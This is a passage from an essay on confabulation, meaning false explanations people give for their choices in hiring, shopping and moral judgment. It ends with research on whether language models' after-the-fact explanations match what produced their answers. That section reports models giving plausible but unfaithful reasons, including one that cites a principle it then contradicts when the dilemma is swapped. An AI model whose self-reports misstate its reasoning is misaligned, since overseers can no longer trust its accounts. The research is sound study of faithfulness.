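Other people also act on the reasons they hear. Suppose the director tells her company that Arya and several other women lacked confidence at interview, and the company pays for interview training. Nobody looks for bias, because everyone thinks the problem is confidence. But Arya was already as confident as Tim, so more practice is unlikely to help her. Even if the next woman is clearly more confident than the man she competes with, the director may decide that experience matters more. Evaluators in some hiring experiments shifted their criteria in this way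 to suit the candidate they preferred.

Training the women would still be the wrong remedy if the director's bias worked by making men seem more confident to her. The company would have to change how the director judges confidence, for example by giving written transcripts of the answers to a scorer who can't tell the candidates' gender.

The candidates may also learn the wrong lesson. Arya could spend months working on a weakness she doesn't have, or give up on jobs she could do well. Tim may tell his friends that confidence got him the job. If he does well, other managers who heard the director's explanation may start to look for confident people too, although his success isn't evidence that confident people do better than others.

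These are inferences from an imagined case. Bortolotti uses the director to show how a biased decision can lead to false beliefs, not to measure the damage to other people. The amount of damage will depend on whether anyone checks the explanation before acting on it.

The stocking study shows how easily a wrong reason could mislead a business. Suppose the four identical pairs had come from four competing firms. The firm whose pair was on the right would have learned that its stockings were the most popular and that people praised their softness. It might then have paid for softer yarn, while the firm whose pair was on the left tried to improve a product that was just as good. The firms might have discovered the mistake by repeating the survey with the pairs in a different order.

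## What psychological and social good can a wrong reason do?

A wrong reason can still be useful to the person who gives it. Bortolotti argues that everyday confabulation supports people's sense of agency, their sense that they act for reasons and can achieve what they set out to do. She thinks this helps them cope and sometimes helps them learn. On Imperfect Cognitions, a philosophy blog, she denies that confabulation is good for us all things considered, but says that anyone trying to reduce it should think about what people might lose.

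### Competence, coherence and conversation

A shopper who says she chose stockings for their softness can see herself as a competent judge of quality. If she said "I don't know", or learned that their position had influenced her, she would have to accept that she might have chosen for no good reason.

An explanation can also connect one choice with others. The director can use the values she attributes to herself to make sense of her past decisions and predict future ones. People's preferences vary a good deal with circumstances, but Bortolotti thinks people maintain an impression of stability partly by confabulating.

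Finally, a stated reason gives other people something to discuss. If the director tells a hiring panel that Tim has more experience, a colleague can compare the CVs and object, and the director may reconsider. Bortolotti counts this as a benefit to knowledge, whether or not the conversation makes anyone feel better.

She bases all three benefits on research into dementia and amnesia. Laura, for example, has advanced dementia and says she was at the office this morning, when she was in hospital. Her story preserves the fact that she once had a job, and it lets her feel capable. Henry's claim that his children were adopted made his few remaining memories fit together. People with failing memories may also avoid company for fear of making mistakes. Those who keep telling their stories, even inaccurate ones, stay in touch with others and hold on to more of what they still remember correctly.

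A healthy shopper, by contrast, still remembers her own life, and not knowing why she picked a pair of stockings is unlikely to make her avoid her friends. Bortolotti accepts that the benefits of giving a wrong reason are less evident in everyday cases, and that it may not matter much whether someone seems competent at choosing stockings. She expects explanations of moral judgments and hiring decisions to matter more, because people identify with those judgments and decisions.

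### From an explanation to better results

Bortolotti's argument that a wrong reason can bring a practical benefit depends on several steps. Giving the reason has to make the person feel more competent or coherent. That feeling has to reduce her self-doubt and keep her going through difficulty. Her persistence then has to bring better results, which may include new knowledge.

For the first step, Bortolotti relies mainly on studies of memory loss. The nearest evidence from healthy people may be Oettingen's finding that people who had behaved competitively without knowing why felt less bad when an innocent explanation was available. But this experiment measured discomfort rather than a sense of competence, and it used a doubtful kind of hidden cue.

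The later steps depend on research into self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself too favourably, and self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can do what a task requires. Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, challenged the common view that mental health requires an accurate picture of oneself. They argued that most people overrate themselves, their control over events and their future, and that these illusions seem to help them be happy and care about others. Bortolotti cites later work in which people who self-enhance persist more after setbacks and plan and solve problems more effectively, at least in some areas of life.

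However, these studies concern people's general view of themselves. Someone can think highly of herself without explaining her choices, and one invented reason may not make her more confident. Success also makes people confident, so a link between the two doesn't show which came first.

### Job seekers who thought their preferences were stable

Bortolotti's most specific evidence about coherence comes from students looking for their first job after graduation. Wells and Iyengar (2005), in *Positive illusions of preference consistency*, surveyed two groups of American students online in autumn, February and May of their final year. The first group began with 548 students from 11 colleges and universities, and the second with 609 from five of those institutions. Only a little over half of each group completed the final survey.

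In each survey, the first group listed up to ten things they wanted from a job. The researchers measured how stable a student's preferences were between two surveys by dividing the number of items on both lists by the number of different items across the two. Someone who listed seven items each time, with three in common, would score 3/11, or 27%. The average from autumn to May was 26%. The students also rated, from 1 to 9, how far they agreed that their preferences had stayed the same. Their average rating in May was 5.6, and their ratings were almost unrelated to how much their lists had changed.

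The second group ranked the same 13 job characteristics each time, so that no student could leave "good salary" off her second list just because she didn't think of it. Their autumn and May rankings had little in common, with an average correlation of about 0.13. When they tried to recall an earlier ranking, their answer was closer to their current ranking than the actual earlier one was.

In both groups, students who believed their preferences had been stable tended to feel less stressed, worried or regretful. In the first group, each extra point of believed stability was associated with negative emotion 0.11 points lower in May and satisfaction with an accepted job 0.23 points higher, both on nine-point scales.

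Students who believed their preferences were more stable also received more job offers, but only if their stated preferences had changed a lot. For these students in the first group, the researchers' statistical model predicted 0.39 offers for someone who rated her stability at 1 and 0.94 for someone who rated it at 8. In the second group, the predictions were 0.40 and 0.99. Among students whose preferences had changed less, believed stability was barely related to offers in the first group and was associated with fewer offers in the second.

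Wells and Iyengar suggest that the illusion spared students some anxiety, which made them seem more competent to recruiters. When they controlled for negative emotion, the link between believed stability and job offers weakened in the first group and disappeared in the second. This fits Bortolotti's account well, since a false belief about oneself reduces distress and leads to better results.

The result also fits the reverse order, in which the offers led to the belief. The students reported their offers, their mood and their belief about stability in the same final survey. A student with three offers may feel cheerful in May and believe, looking back, that she always knew what she wanted. Wells and Iyengar reply that the link between believed stability and mood remained when they controlled for the number of offers. Offers are therefore less likely to explain the whole link with mood, but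 this doesn't show that the belief brought in any offers. In the first group, the belief about stability that students held in February had almost no correlation (0.04) with the number of offers they had by May. That figure covers all the students, so it could hide an effect among those with unstable preferences, but it doesn't support the idea that the belief came first.

Bortolotti says the successful students obtained "desirable job offers", but the researchers counted offers without rating them. More importantly, nobody asked the students to explain a choice. The study is about the belief that one's preferences are stable, and we don't know whether wrong reasons helped produce that belief. Wells and Iyengar add that any benefits may be limited to cultures that value consistency, such as those in North America, and may fade once people start the job.

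Less distress may be worth having for its own sake, but it doesn't guarantee success. Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006), in *Doing Better But Feeling Worse*, measured how determined graduating students were to find the best possible option rather than one that was good enough. The most determined students found jobs with starting salaries 20% higher than those of the least determined, but they felt worse during the search and were less satisfied with the jobs they got.

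Bortolotti cites no experiment in which everyday confabulation brings the benefits she describes. Researchers could test for these benefits by repeating the stocking survey and randomly assigning participants to three groups. They would ask the first group why they made their choice, ask the second nothing, and tell the third that position affects choices like theirs. Everyone would then rate their own judgment and work on a difficult puzzle. If the people who gave reasons rated their judgment higher and persisted longer than both other groups, Bortolotti's account would have some direct support.

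The poster study, in which looking for reasons led to less satisfying choices, is a reason not to assume this result. But the students looked for reasons before choosing, so the study doesn't show whether explaining a choice afterward would help or harm.

### Epistemic innocence

Bortolotti's more ambitious claim is that confabulation can be "epistemically innocent". "Epistemic" means to do with knowledge, and Imperfect Cognitions (2019) gives the definition. A belief or other mental state is epistemically innocent if it is irrational or inaccurate but meets two conditions:

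- It works in a way that could increase the person's chance of gaining knowledge or understanding.
- No less costly alternative that would bring the same benefit is available to her.

Bortolotti and her colleagues have applied the idea to delusions and unrealistic optimism as well as confabulation. An innocent belief can still do more harm than good to a person's knowledge, because the definition doesn't require the benefit to outweigh the harm.

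The director's explanation seems to meet the first condition if it leads a colleague to compare the CVs and correct her. Whether it meets the second depends on what else she could have said. If she had told the panel, "I prefer Tim, but I'm not sure why," her colleagues might have compared the CVs just as carefully, and she wouldn't have made any false claims about Arya. A confident explanation could even discourage them from checking, because it suggests that she has already settled the question.

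Bortolotti replies that the effect of admitting ignorance depends on how people understand the admission. If they think there is an answer the speaker hasn't found, it invites discussion at least as well as a confabulation would, and perhaps better. If they think the speaker chose at random, there is nothing to discuss. She adds that saying "I don't know" wouldn't help speakers see themselves as competent decision makers.

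This reply concedes a lot. When listeners understand the admission in the first way, it brings the benefit of discussion with fewer drawbacks, so confabulation fails the second condition unless the speaker couldn't have made the admission. Bortolotti can say that the speaker usually couldn't, since people who confabulate don't realize that they don't know. But a colleague could help the speaker realize this by asking, "Could anything else have influenced you?"

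Keeping a conversation going can also conflict with correcting a mistake. Bortolotti considers the worry that people will stop listening to someone whose explanations turn out to be baseless. She thinks this risk is smaller in everyday life than in dementia, particularly when the explanation involves no further false beliefs. But people are also least likely to correct explanations of that kind, such as Freya's about her nightgown.

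### When the accurate reason becomes available

Bortolotti argues that the shoppers' original explanations in the stocking study could still be innocent even if an experimenter later told them about the effect of position. The new explanation would be better grounded, but it wouldn't bring the same benefits. A shopper who says that position probably influenced her understands her choice better, but she can't use this explanation to think of herself as a discerning customer.

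This reply locates the benefit in the sense of competence instead of in discussion. That sense benefits knowledge only if it makes people better at finding things out, which depends on the steps with the weakest evidence. The shopper's confabulation may also have been innocent before she spoke to the experimenter, but once she accepts what the experimenter tells her, she can't sincerely go on saying that she chose for softness alone.

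Bortolotti proposes finding ways to override or compensate for influences that don't reflect a person's values, so that people can see their choices as the result of deliberation. A director could commit to her criteria before learning the candidates' gender, as evaluators did in one of Uhlmann and Cohen's experiments. If this reduces the influence of bias, she has better reason to see herself as a competent judge. She would get the benefit Bortolotti values without a false account of her decision.

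### When nobody challenges the explanation

In The Brains Blog's *Confabulation*, Bortolotti discusses a more disturbing case, raised by the philosopher Elly Vintiadis. A man pushes his partner, and she explains it by saying that he had been drinking, or that all couples fight. These excuses preserve her sense of agency and hold off a growing feeling of helplessness. Because she believes nothing unusual has happened, she may mention it to friends, and one of them may tell her it is abuse.

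But in a society where men commonly beat women, her friends may agree with her. Her explanation then won't lead her to understand what is happening, and it may help keep her in danger. Vintiadis argues that if the director's confabulation is innocent, the victim's must be too, even though it brings her no real benefit in knowledge.

Bortolotti answers that an irrational belief has only the potential to be innocent. Whether a particular belief is innocent depends on the person's state of mind, the evidence they can get and the people they talk to. Bortolotti says she wants to make room for the possibility that some irrational beliefs benefit knowledge, not to declare any particular belief innocent. She also thinks that considering this possibility changes how we respond to people. Someone with an irrational belief may be intellectually lazy, but they may also lack the evidence for a better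 belief, or be unable for now to face a bleaker one.

That is a humane way to treat the victim, but it mixes up whether she is to blame with whether her excuse helps her learn the truth. If she can't yet face the truth, we have a reason not to blame her, but it doesn't follow that her excuse brings her any closer to it. The word "innocence" makes this mistake easy because it suggests freedom from blame, while the definition also requires a potential gain in knowledge.

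The reply also weakens the case for the director. Her explanation can prompt a useful correction only if someone on the panel is willing to question it, and colleagues who share her bias may also think that Tim seemed more confident. Bortolotti notes that such an explanation makes the bias harder to detect. The argument shows that a wrong reason could lead to knowledge when listeners are willing to question it, but we would have to study real conversations to find out how often this happens.

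People sometimes give others an explanation to prevent correction. A reader of Bortolotti's post described political arguments that give an audience a ready answer to anything that might change their minds. Bortolotti agreed, and gave the example of governments that hide their incompetence by claiming the country is too well organized for covid to hit it badly. People who repeat such a claim may feel competent and get on well with one another, but it gives them a reason to ignore warnings.

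### Explaining away one's conduct

Jefferson thinks that whether a wrong reason does moral good depends less on its accuracy than on the principle it expresses. Someone who falsely credits herself with kindness may feel some pressure to be kind in future, but someone who gives a beggar nothing and tells herself that beggars only buy drugs has a reason to refuse the next one too.

Jefferson even thinks an accurate account can be worse for someone's future behaviour than a flattering one. A man who failed to stand up to a bully may say, correctly, that he is a bit of a coward. If he concludes that he can't act bravely, he may stop trying. A more flattering explanation might have left him feeling able to do better. This is plausible, but an honest account needn't be so discouraging. He could say he was frightened that day, which is true and leaves him free to behave differently next time.

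The moral danger is that people may lower their standards to fit what they have done. Jefferson describes someone who tells a small lie and decides that everyone lies in such situations. A bigger lie then seems only slightly worse than the one she has already excused. A consultant can slip in the same way, first overcharging clients by an amount too small to trouble him, then gradually billing for more time he hasn't worked. Jefferson also cites Catholic officials who justified covering up child abuse by saying that disclosure would damage the Church's authority.

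She expects the strongest effects, good or bad, when a person uses the same reason both to explain and to justify an action. She contrasts this with someone who refuses to lend a friend money for a business and attributes the refusal to envy, when he was really worried about his own finances. He is wrong about his motive, but he doesn't think envy justified the refusal, so his explanation gives him no principle to live up to and no excuse for refusing again.

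Jefferson is right that a false explanation can express a good principle, but the explanation can still do harm. The director's criteria were respectable, which helped to hide her bias.

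## Can an invented reason guide later choices well?

In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, argues that people can learn from a reason they invented for an action, even though it was not the real reason. Bortolotti looked for the benefits of invented reasons in how they make people feel and in the conversations they start, whereas Cushman thinks the action itself contains useful information, which people can extract by inventing a reason for it.

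### What an action can teach

People sometimes reason about what to do, which Cushman defines as choosing the action that best satisfies their desires, given their beliefs. But instincts, habits and social norms can also produce actions directly, and these actions usually serve people well. Natural selection shaped our instincts, our habits form through reward and punishment, and harmful norms tend to die out. A baby who pulls back from a steep drop needn't believe that heights are dangerous, but babies have this instinct because heights are dangerous.

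Suppose someone now treats such an action as if she had reasoned her way to it, and asks what she would have had to believe and want. Cushman describes this inference with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(desires, beliefs | action) ∝ P(action | desires, beliefs) × P(desires, beliefs)

The left side is the probability that someone has certain desires and beliefs, given their action. It is proportional to how likely a person with those desires and beliefs would be to act that way, multiplied by how probable the desires and beliefs were to begin with. A woman who recoils from a snake could suppose that she believes snakes bite or that she believes they shoot crossbows. Either belief would explain the recoil, but the one about crossbows was improbable to begin with. Cushman claims only that simpler mental processes may approximate this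 calculation, not that people carry it out.

Finally, she adopts the belief and can use it to plan. Her explanation is unfaithful because she had no such belief when she recoiled. Cushman calls it a "useful fiction".

Cushman argues that turning an instinct or habit that already works into a belief is useful because habits are quick but rigid. Someone who always switches on the light when she enters a room will do it even when a baby is asleep there. A belief about what the switch does lets her decide each time. People can also keep a habit after forgetting what taught it to them, so the belief may be new to them.

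Inventing a reason can also give a person a new goal. Cushman's example is a tennis player who habitually runs to the net after serving because this has won her points in the past. If she explains that she wanted to attack while her opponent was off balance, she gains a goal she can plan around.

### The same inference, right and wrong

Imagine that Nadia always skips the prawns at a buffet without thinking about it. She ate them several times as a child and was ill each time, but she has forgotten this. When a friend asks why she skipped them, she says that prawns make her ill. Her explanation is true, even though she wasn't thinking of it at the buffet. It can also protect her when her habit wouldn't, because she may now ask whether a curry contains shrimp paste, which she wouldn't notice by looking.

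Omar also avoids the prawns. He ate them once as a child, a few hours before he fell ill with a stomach virus. He gives the same explanation as Nadia, turns down curries he would enjoy, and keeps prawns from his daughter. Because he never eats prawns, he doesn't find out that he is wrong.

How often people end up like Nadia depends on how many habits are accidental. Suppose prawns harm 50 people out of 1,000, and 40 of those 50 habitually avoid them. Of the 950 people they don't harm, 38 avoid them by accident, as Omar does. If all 78 avoiders conclude that prawns harm them, 40 (51%) will be right, whereas only 5% of all 1,000 people would be right to conclude this. The habit is therefore evidence of harm, but it doesn't justify certainty. If accidental avoidance were five times as common, only 40 of 230 avoiders (17%) would be right.

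The belief might still help Omar. Missing a curry is a small loss and an allergic reaction can be serious, so it can make sense to be cautious about a food that is probably harmless. Cushman claims only that rationalizing helps on average, so Omar's case isn't a counterexample. But the claim depends on figures like these, which I had to invent.

Cushman expects people to ignore actions they can easily dismiss as mistakes. Someone who jumps away from a rubber snake won't conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous. Omar could dismiss his habit the same way only if he remembered the virus.

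### How often people do this

In commentaries published with Cushman's article, some researchers doubted that people rationalize very often. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer reexamined one of his main examples, a study in which experimenters convinced people that they had subliminally chosen one of two holiday destinations they had rated equally. People then rated the supposedly chosen destination higher, but only by an average of 0.08 points on a six-point scale. The study also did not record anyone inventing a belief or desire to explain the change.

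Cushman also discusses women in Fiji who avoid certain seafoods while pregnant or nursing. Most of these foods contain toxins that are especially risky for fetuses and infants. He says most mothers avoid them simply because it is the norm, and that a mother who rationalized her behaviour might work out the danger. Dahl and Waltzer point out that most of the mothers already believed the foods were risky when the original researchers interviewed them. The mothers may have inferred this from their own behaviour, as Cushman's theory would predict, or their elders may have told them.

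In research by Dahl and his colleagues, 81% of people said it would be wrong to push one man to his death to save five others, and nearly half of them explained that he had nothing to do with the situation. When the researchers changed the story so that he had tried to kill the five, only 27% thought pushing him was wrong. The factor people cited did affect their judgments, at least as a group. But people have to think through a moral dilemma, so this result is weak evidence about habits.

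Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach question whether people rationalize habits at all. Suppose someone switches on a light out of habit. When the light is useful, she already has a belief and a desire that justify switching it on. When it wakes the baby, she says she forgot the baby was there, without inventing a reason. This fairly describes habits whose purpose people remember, but it doesn't cover Nadia's.

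Rebecca Saxe and Daniel Nettle ask for evidence of the benefit. If Cushman is right, people who rationalize more should make better plans, and training people to rationalize should improve their planning. They found surprisingly little in the article about whether this happens. They suggest that cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people solve problems and reduces self-harm, may work partly by encouraging rationalization. But therapists also teach people to question their explanations, so the therapy's success is weak evidence that inventing more of them helps.

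### Benefits that depend on other people

Other commentators agree that rationalizing is useful but think that most of the benefit is social. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, argue that when a person's beliefs, desires and actions fit together, even if the beliefs are false, others can predict what she will do, which makes her a more attractive partner. In an earlier study of theirs, people thought that a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than to work, although the child's circumstances were the same. The participants adjusted a factual belief to fit a moral judgment, though they weren't explaining their own behaviour.

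Stanford and colleagues also think that the process Cushman describes could run out of control. Suppose a woman walks her dog along the road instead of the river, without knowing why, and decides that the river route frightens her. The next day, whatever kept her away from the river still affects her, and the fear adds to it. She avoids the river more strongly than her fear alone would explain, so she infers that she is more afraid than she thought. Her fear grows in this way over many walks until she is terrified.

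She could avoid this by treating all her walks as one piece of evidence, since the same influences produced them. But she would have to suspect a common source, and people who invent reasons usually don't know what caused their actions. Cushman leaves open how the mind settles conflicts between what people believe and what their habits or instincts make them do.

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks people put their reasons into words largely for others to use. Partners in a shared task can then predict each other, learners can tell which parts of an action to copy, and each generation can criticize and build on what earlier ones believed. Much of this requires the reasons to be roughly accurate. If a baker credits her good bread to the flour when it really comes from letting the dough rise slowly, an apprentice who believes her will buy the flour and hurry the dough. But an inaccurate reason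 can still help others predict what she will do, since her customers can rely on her to keep buying that flour.

Cushman accepts that rationalizing may have social functions as well as the one he describes. Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier reply that a social account and Cushman's predict different things. If people rationalized to improve their own plans, it shouldn't matter much who was watching, yet people are less inclined to rationalize what they did in private. In a study from 2000, having to justify a choice made people in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise option and Americans less likely to. Both groups moved towards what their own culture would approve of. That is good evidence that people adapt their reasons to an audience, although it doesn't rule out that they also learn from those reasons.

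### When the action carries no information

An action may also have a cause that provides no useful information. Jake Quilty-Dunn cites a study in which people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined than people who had eaten cashews to believe that cows have emotions. What they ate is no evidence about whether cows have emotions. He thinks changes of belief like this protect people's good opinion of themselves and keep them motivated.

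In an example from Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel, a newsstand cashier mistakenly gives Dana $20 in change instead of $1. Dana tells herself that anyone so careless shouldn't be selling newspapers, and that he sold her a damp one last week, so she keeps the money. She would have thought it wrong for anyone else to keep it. She wants the money first, then looks for a reason that allows her to take it, and might have given it back if she hadn't found one. Cushman's account starts from actions people have already performed, so it doesn't explain what Dana is doing.

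Jason D'Cruz suggests separating rationalization that starts from wishful thinking from rationalization that extracts information from instincts, norms and habits. It would be useful to know whether the same mental processes produce both. If they do, people might be unable to give up one without losing the other.

Whether an invented reason guides later choices well probably also depends on feedback. If the tennis player adopts a bad aim, she will lose points and may reconsider. But D'Cruz imagines a scientist who dismisses her colleagues' criticism by telling herself that her ideas are too original for them to understand. She treats criticism that could have corrected her as support for this explanation.

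### Giving a reason as a commitment

Altay and Mercier think that someone who justifies a decision tells her listeners that she shares their values, that she based the decision on those values, and that she will keep following them. If she later ignores them, her reputation suffers. Her claim about future decisions can therefore turn out to be true even if her explanation of the past one is false.

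In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran argues that people don't normally find out what they believe by observing themselves. If a woman is asked whether she believes it will rain, she thinks about the weather, not about her own mind. In answering, she makes up her mind and takes responsibility for the answer. For Moran, she has authority over her beliefs because what she thinks is up to her, and she can have this authority without being an expert on the causes of her behaviour.

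*Authoring choices and constructing the self*, a post on The Brains Blog, applies this idea to shoppers who wrongly explain a choice between identical items. By giving what they think is their best reason, they make the choice their own, even though something else caused it. The post adds that people who have given a reason for an attitude can compare it with their other attitudes and revise it when they get new evidence.

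However, people don't always act on what they have sincerely decided. Strijbos and de Bruin (2015), in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*, describe a parent who concludes that time with the children matters more than a promotion, but keeps working late. Each time the spouse complains, the parent reconsiders and reaches the same conclusion. Eventually the spouse stops listening and wants the parent to find out what causes the late nights and do something about it.

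Moran distinguishes making up one's mind from treating it from the outside, and he counts techniques for managing oneself as the latter. Strijbos and de Bruin reply that people can have good reasons to use these techniques. They prefer the philosopher Victoria McGeer's view that people earn authority over what they say about themselves by living up to it, using whatever reminders, routines or help from friends they need. On this view, a parent who arranges to collect the children at five o'clock has a better claim to value time with them than one who only thinks about it.

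### False of one choice and true of the next

Strijbos and de Bruin apply this to a variation on the stocking study in which the pairs really differ. A shopper takes one pair because of its position but says she preferred its knit. She then keeps the knit in mind, buys only stockings with that pattern, and recommends them to her friends. Strijbos and de Bruin say of her claimed preference that "she has made it true ever since".

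This is right about her preference, but it leaves the original explanation as wrong as it was.

| What the shopper says | On the day of the survey | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| "I took that pair because of its knit." | False | Still false |
| "I choose stockings for their knit." | Not yet true | True |

In a footnote, Strijbos and de Bruin suggest that one could even say that she did choose the original pair for its knit, because she formed the preference at some unnoticed moment during the study. Her explanation was faithful if she formed the preference before choosing and it made a difference to her choice. If she formed it afterwards, it did not cause that choice, and her later purchases cannot change that.

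Her later purchases also have to depend on the knit. If she always buys from a shop that puts this knit on the right, her choices will match her stated reason even if position still determines them. An experimenter could move the knit to the left and see whether she still chooses it.

### Do people act on the reasons they gave?

The idea that reasons are commitments needs a similar test. Researchers need to know whether people follow the particular reason they gave, and do so more than people who made the same choice but never had to explain it. Showing that people choose the same thing again isn't enough, because that can happen without any stated reason. Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones cite an experiment in which capuchin monkeys came to like a treat less after rejecting it.

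Existing experiments mostly record which option or opinion people prefer later, not whether they apply their stated reason to something new. After accepting and defending a swapped choice, people often shift towards it in later choices. But Philip Pärnamets, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, who have run many of these experiments, report that some people argue for the swapped option and then go back to their original choice, apparently ignoring what they have just said. The Swedish study of political opinions did not settle whether having to explain an altered answer adds to the later shift in opinion.

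Levy describes another kind of experiment, in which people write an essay defending a view they don't hold. They tend to move towards that view if the experimenter simply asks them to write the essay, but not if they are paid. Both groups produce arguments for the view, so producing arguments can't be enough to change someone's mind. Paid writers can explain the essay by the money, while unpaid writers may conclude that they must believe some of what they wrote.

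Altay and Mercier add that this sort of change appears in people's stated beliefs but not in their automatic reactions. If so, a new reason may guide someone when she stops to think but have little effect when she acts from habit, as with the parent who keeps working late.

Even when people follow a reason, it can lead them to choose badly, as seems to have happened to the students who analysed their reasons before picking a poster.

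In hiring, though, it might help to hold people to a reason that was false when they gave it. If the director says she chose Tim for his experience, her colleagues can insist on experience next time, when a woman may have more of it than the men. The director may then decide that confidence matters most. Ellis and Schwitzgebel observe that people who are rationalizing move to a new reason when someone defeats the old one. Her colleagues would be more likely to notice the change if they had written down the reason she gave for choosing Tim.

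## Do explanations that language models give after an answer match what produced it?

A company could ask a language model to choose between Tim and Arya, then ask why it chose Tim. The model would probably cite experience or confidence, as the director did. Researchers can check its explanation more thoroughly than hers, because they can repeat the question thousands of times with different details and alter the model itself.

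### How a model produces an answer and a reason

A language model calculates how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. The program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers first train the model to predict a vast amount of human writing, then adjust it to produce responses that people rate highly.

The model processes the two CVs and the question using billions of numbers set during training, and calculates that "Tim" is a more likely answer than "Arya". None of those numbers is labelled with anything like "experience" or "sex". When the user asks why, the model does the same kind of calculation on a longer text that includes its answer and the user's new question. It was trained on many human explanations of hiring decisions, so it can give a sensible reason whatever made "Tim" more likely.

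The explanation may still be right, because the same network produces the choice and the reason, so whatever influenced the choice could also influence the reason. But nothing in the process guarantees that it does. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for an explanation may even change the answer. Having to give reasons similarly changed how people solved the Tower of Hanoi.

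In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues suggested that the demand for convincing explanations may make them less faithful to what produced the answer. They argued that training on human text makes explanations sound human, and that later training rewards explanations that human raters find coherent. In their example, a model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy from irrelevant details, such as the number of days since the last appointment, but cites the white blood cell count. A doctor who finds that reason sensible may accept a bad prediction. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test their suggestion, and researchers had no agreed way to measure faithfulness.

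### Checking a model against its own edits

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) asked models for explanations that could be tested with what they call a self-consistency check. In one case, the model Llama 2 answered that a biology graduate was not a good fit for a senior software job. The researchers asked it to change at most five words of the CV so that it would answer yes, and it replaced the biology degree with one in computer science. They then gave it the edited CV in a fresh conversation, so that the earlier request couldn't influence the result, and it answered yes.

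In other tests, researchers asked the model which words had mattered most to its answer. If its list is right, the model should be unable to answer once the researchers black out those words.

Across five models and four tasks, the results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. For the largest Llama 2 model, edits worked only for film reviews, and lists of important words worked for only two of the other tasks. Madsen and colleagues concluded that people shouldn't generally trust these explanations.

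Those models are now old, but the check has the same weakness with newer ones. Changing the degree on the CV to computer science was enough to change the answer, but this doesn't show that the model rejected the candidate because of the biology degree. It might have rejected the candidate for lack of experience, which the better degree then outweighed. Madsen and colleagues also note that a model could pass the check just by imitating human judgment well. Anyone can guess that a computer science degree helps with a software job, just as Nisbett and Wilson's observers could guess what makes an applicant seem intelligent.

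### Does the explanation help to predict the next answer?

A broader test measures whether an explanation helps predict how the model will answer similar questions. Suppose a model refuses Maya a loan and gives her low income as the reason. A second model sees her application and the refusal, and has to predict what the first model will do with an altered application that lists a higher income and a new job. It predicts another refusal if it hasn't seen the explanation, and approval if it has.

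The researchers then check the first model's actual decision. They repeat this for many applications and calculate the simulatability gain:

simulatability gain = predictor's accuracy with the explanation − predictor's accuracy without it

Here are invented results for 200 altered applications.

| | Right with the explanation | Wrong with the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 132 | 8 | 140 |
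| Wrong without it | 26 | 34 | 60 |
| Total | 158 | 42 | 200 |

The explanations raised the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, which is 30% of the possible improvement. This is a net gain, because the explanations corrected 26 predictions but made eight correct ones wrong.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this measure to 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered two-way questions based on existing datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee was likely to leave, or whom a car should hit when it can't avoid everyone. The altered questions came from the same datasets, and in most datasets they differed from the originals in no more than two details. Five models acted as predictors for 7,000 question pairs.

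Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. On average, explanations produced 43% of the possible improvement for questions about diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas. These figures cover explanations given both before and after the answer, because the researchers randomly varied the order.

Some of the shortfall comes from randomness. A model may answer the same question differently each time, and when it does, no explanation can make its answers fully predictable. When Mayne and colleagues repeated the questions with two of the models, randomness accounted for about a third of the shortfall in one and a seventh in the other.

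They also counted the explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer. These made up 13% to 15% of the explanations from two very small models and about 6% to 9% of those from the large commercial ones. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

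The principle sounds respectable, and only the swapped version casts doubt on it. Similarly, evaluators in some of the hiring experiments valued whichever qualification their preferred candidate had. GPT-5.2 answered each version only once, so its one reversal could be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the altered question changed the person's education or occupation, but not if it changed a sensitive trait (sex, race or age). Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations mislead mostly because models have trouble putting the relevant considerations into words, rather than because they are hiding a social bias.

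They also applied the measure to Olmo 3 at successive stages of its training. Faithfulness seemed to rise during the later stages, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. If the pressure to sound convincing made explanations less faithful overall, we would expect it to fall. But those stages change much more than how convincing the explanations are, so the effect that Agarwal and colleagues feared could exist and be outweighed by the other changes.

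### Explanations borrowed from another model

An explanation could help a predictor just by supplying common sense. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows how much of the possible improvement in prediction each set of explanations produced.

| Family of the model that answered | Its own explanations | Explanations from other families |
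|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

A model's own explanations always helped the predictors more, but explanations from another model still gave 88% to 95% as much benefit. Most of the benefit therefore came from reasoning that another model could supply.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to privileged self-knowledge, information that an outsider who saw only the model's inputs and answers couldn't obtain. The test doesn't quite establish this, because the borrowed explanations came from models that were explaining their own answers and hadn't studied how the first model answered other questions. The observers of people choosing homes and films had a better chance because they saw all 100 choices. A fairer comparison would use a model that had read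 hundreds of the first model's answers before trying to explain the next one.

### Do the explanations help people?

The predictors in that study were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) included 28 human volunteers. The volunteers read a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw GPT-4's explanation and predicted again.

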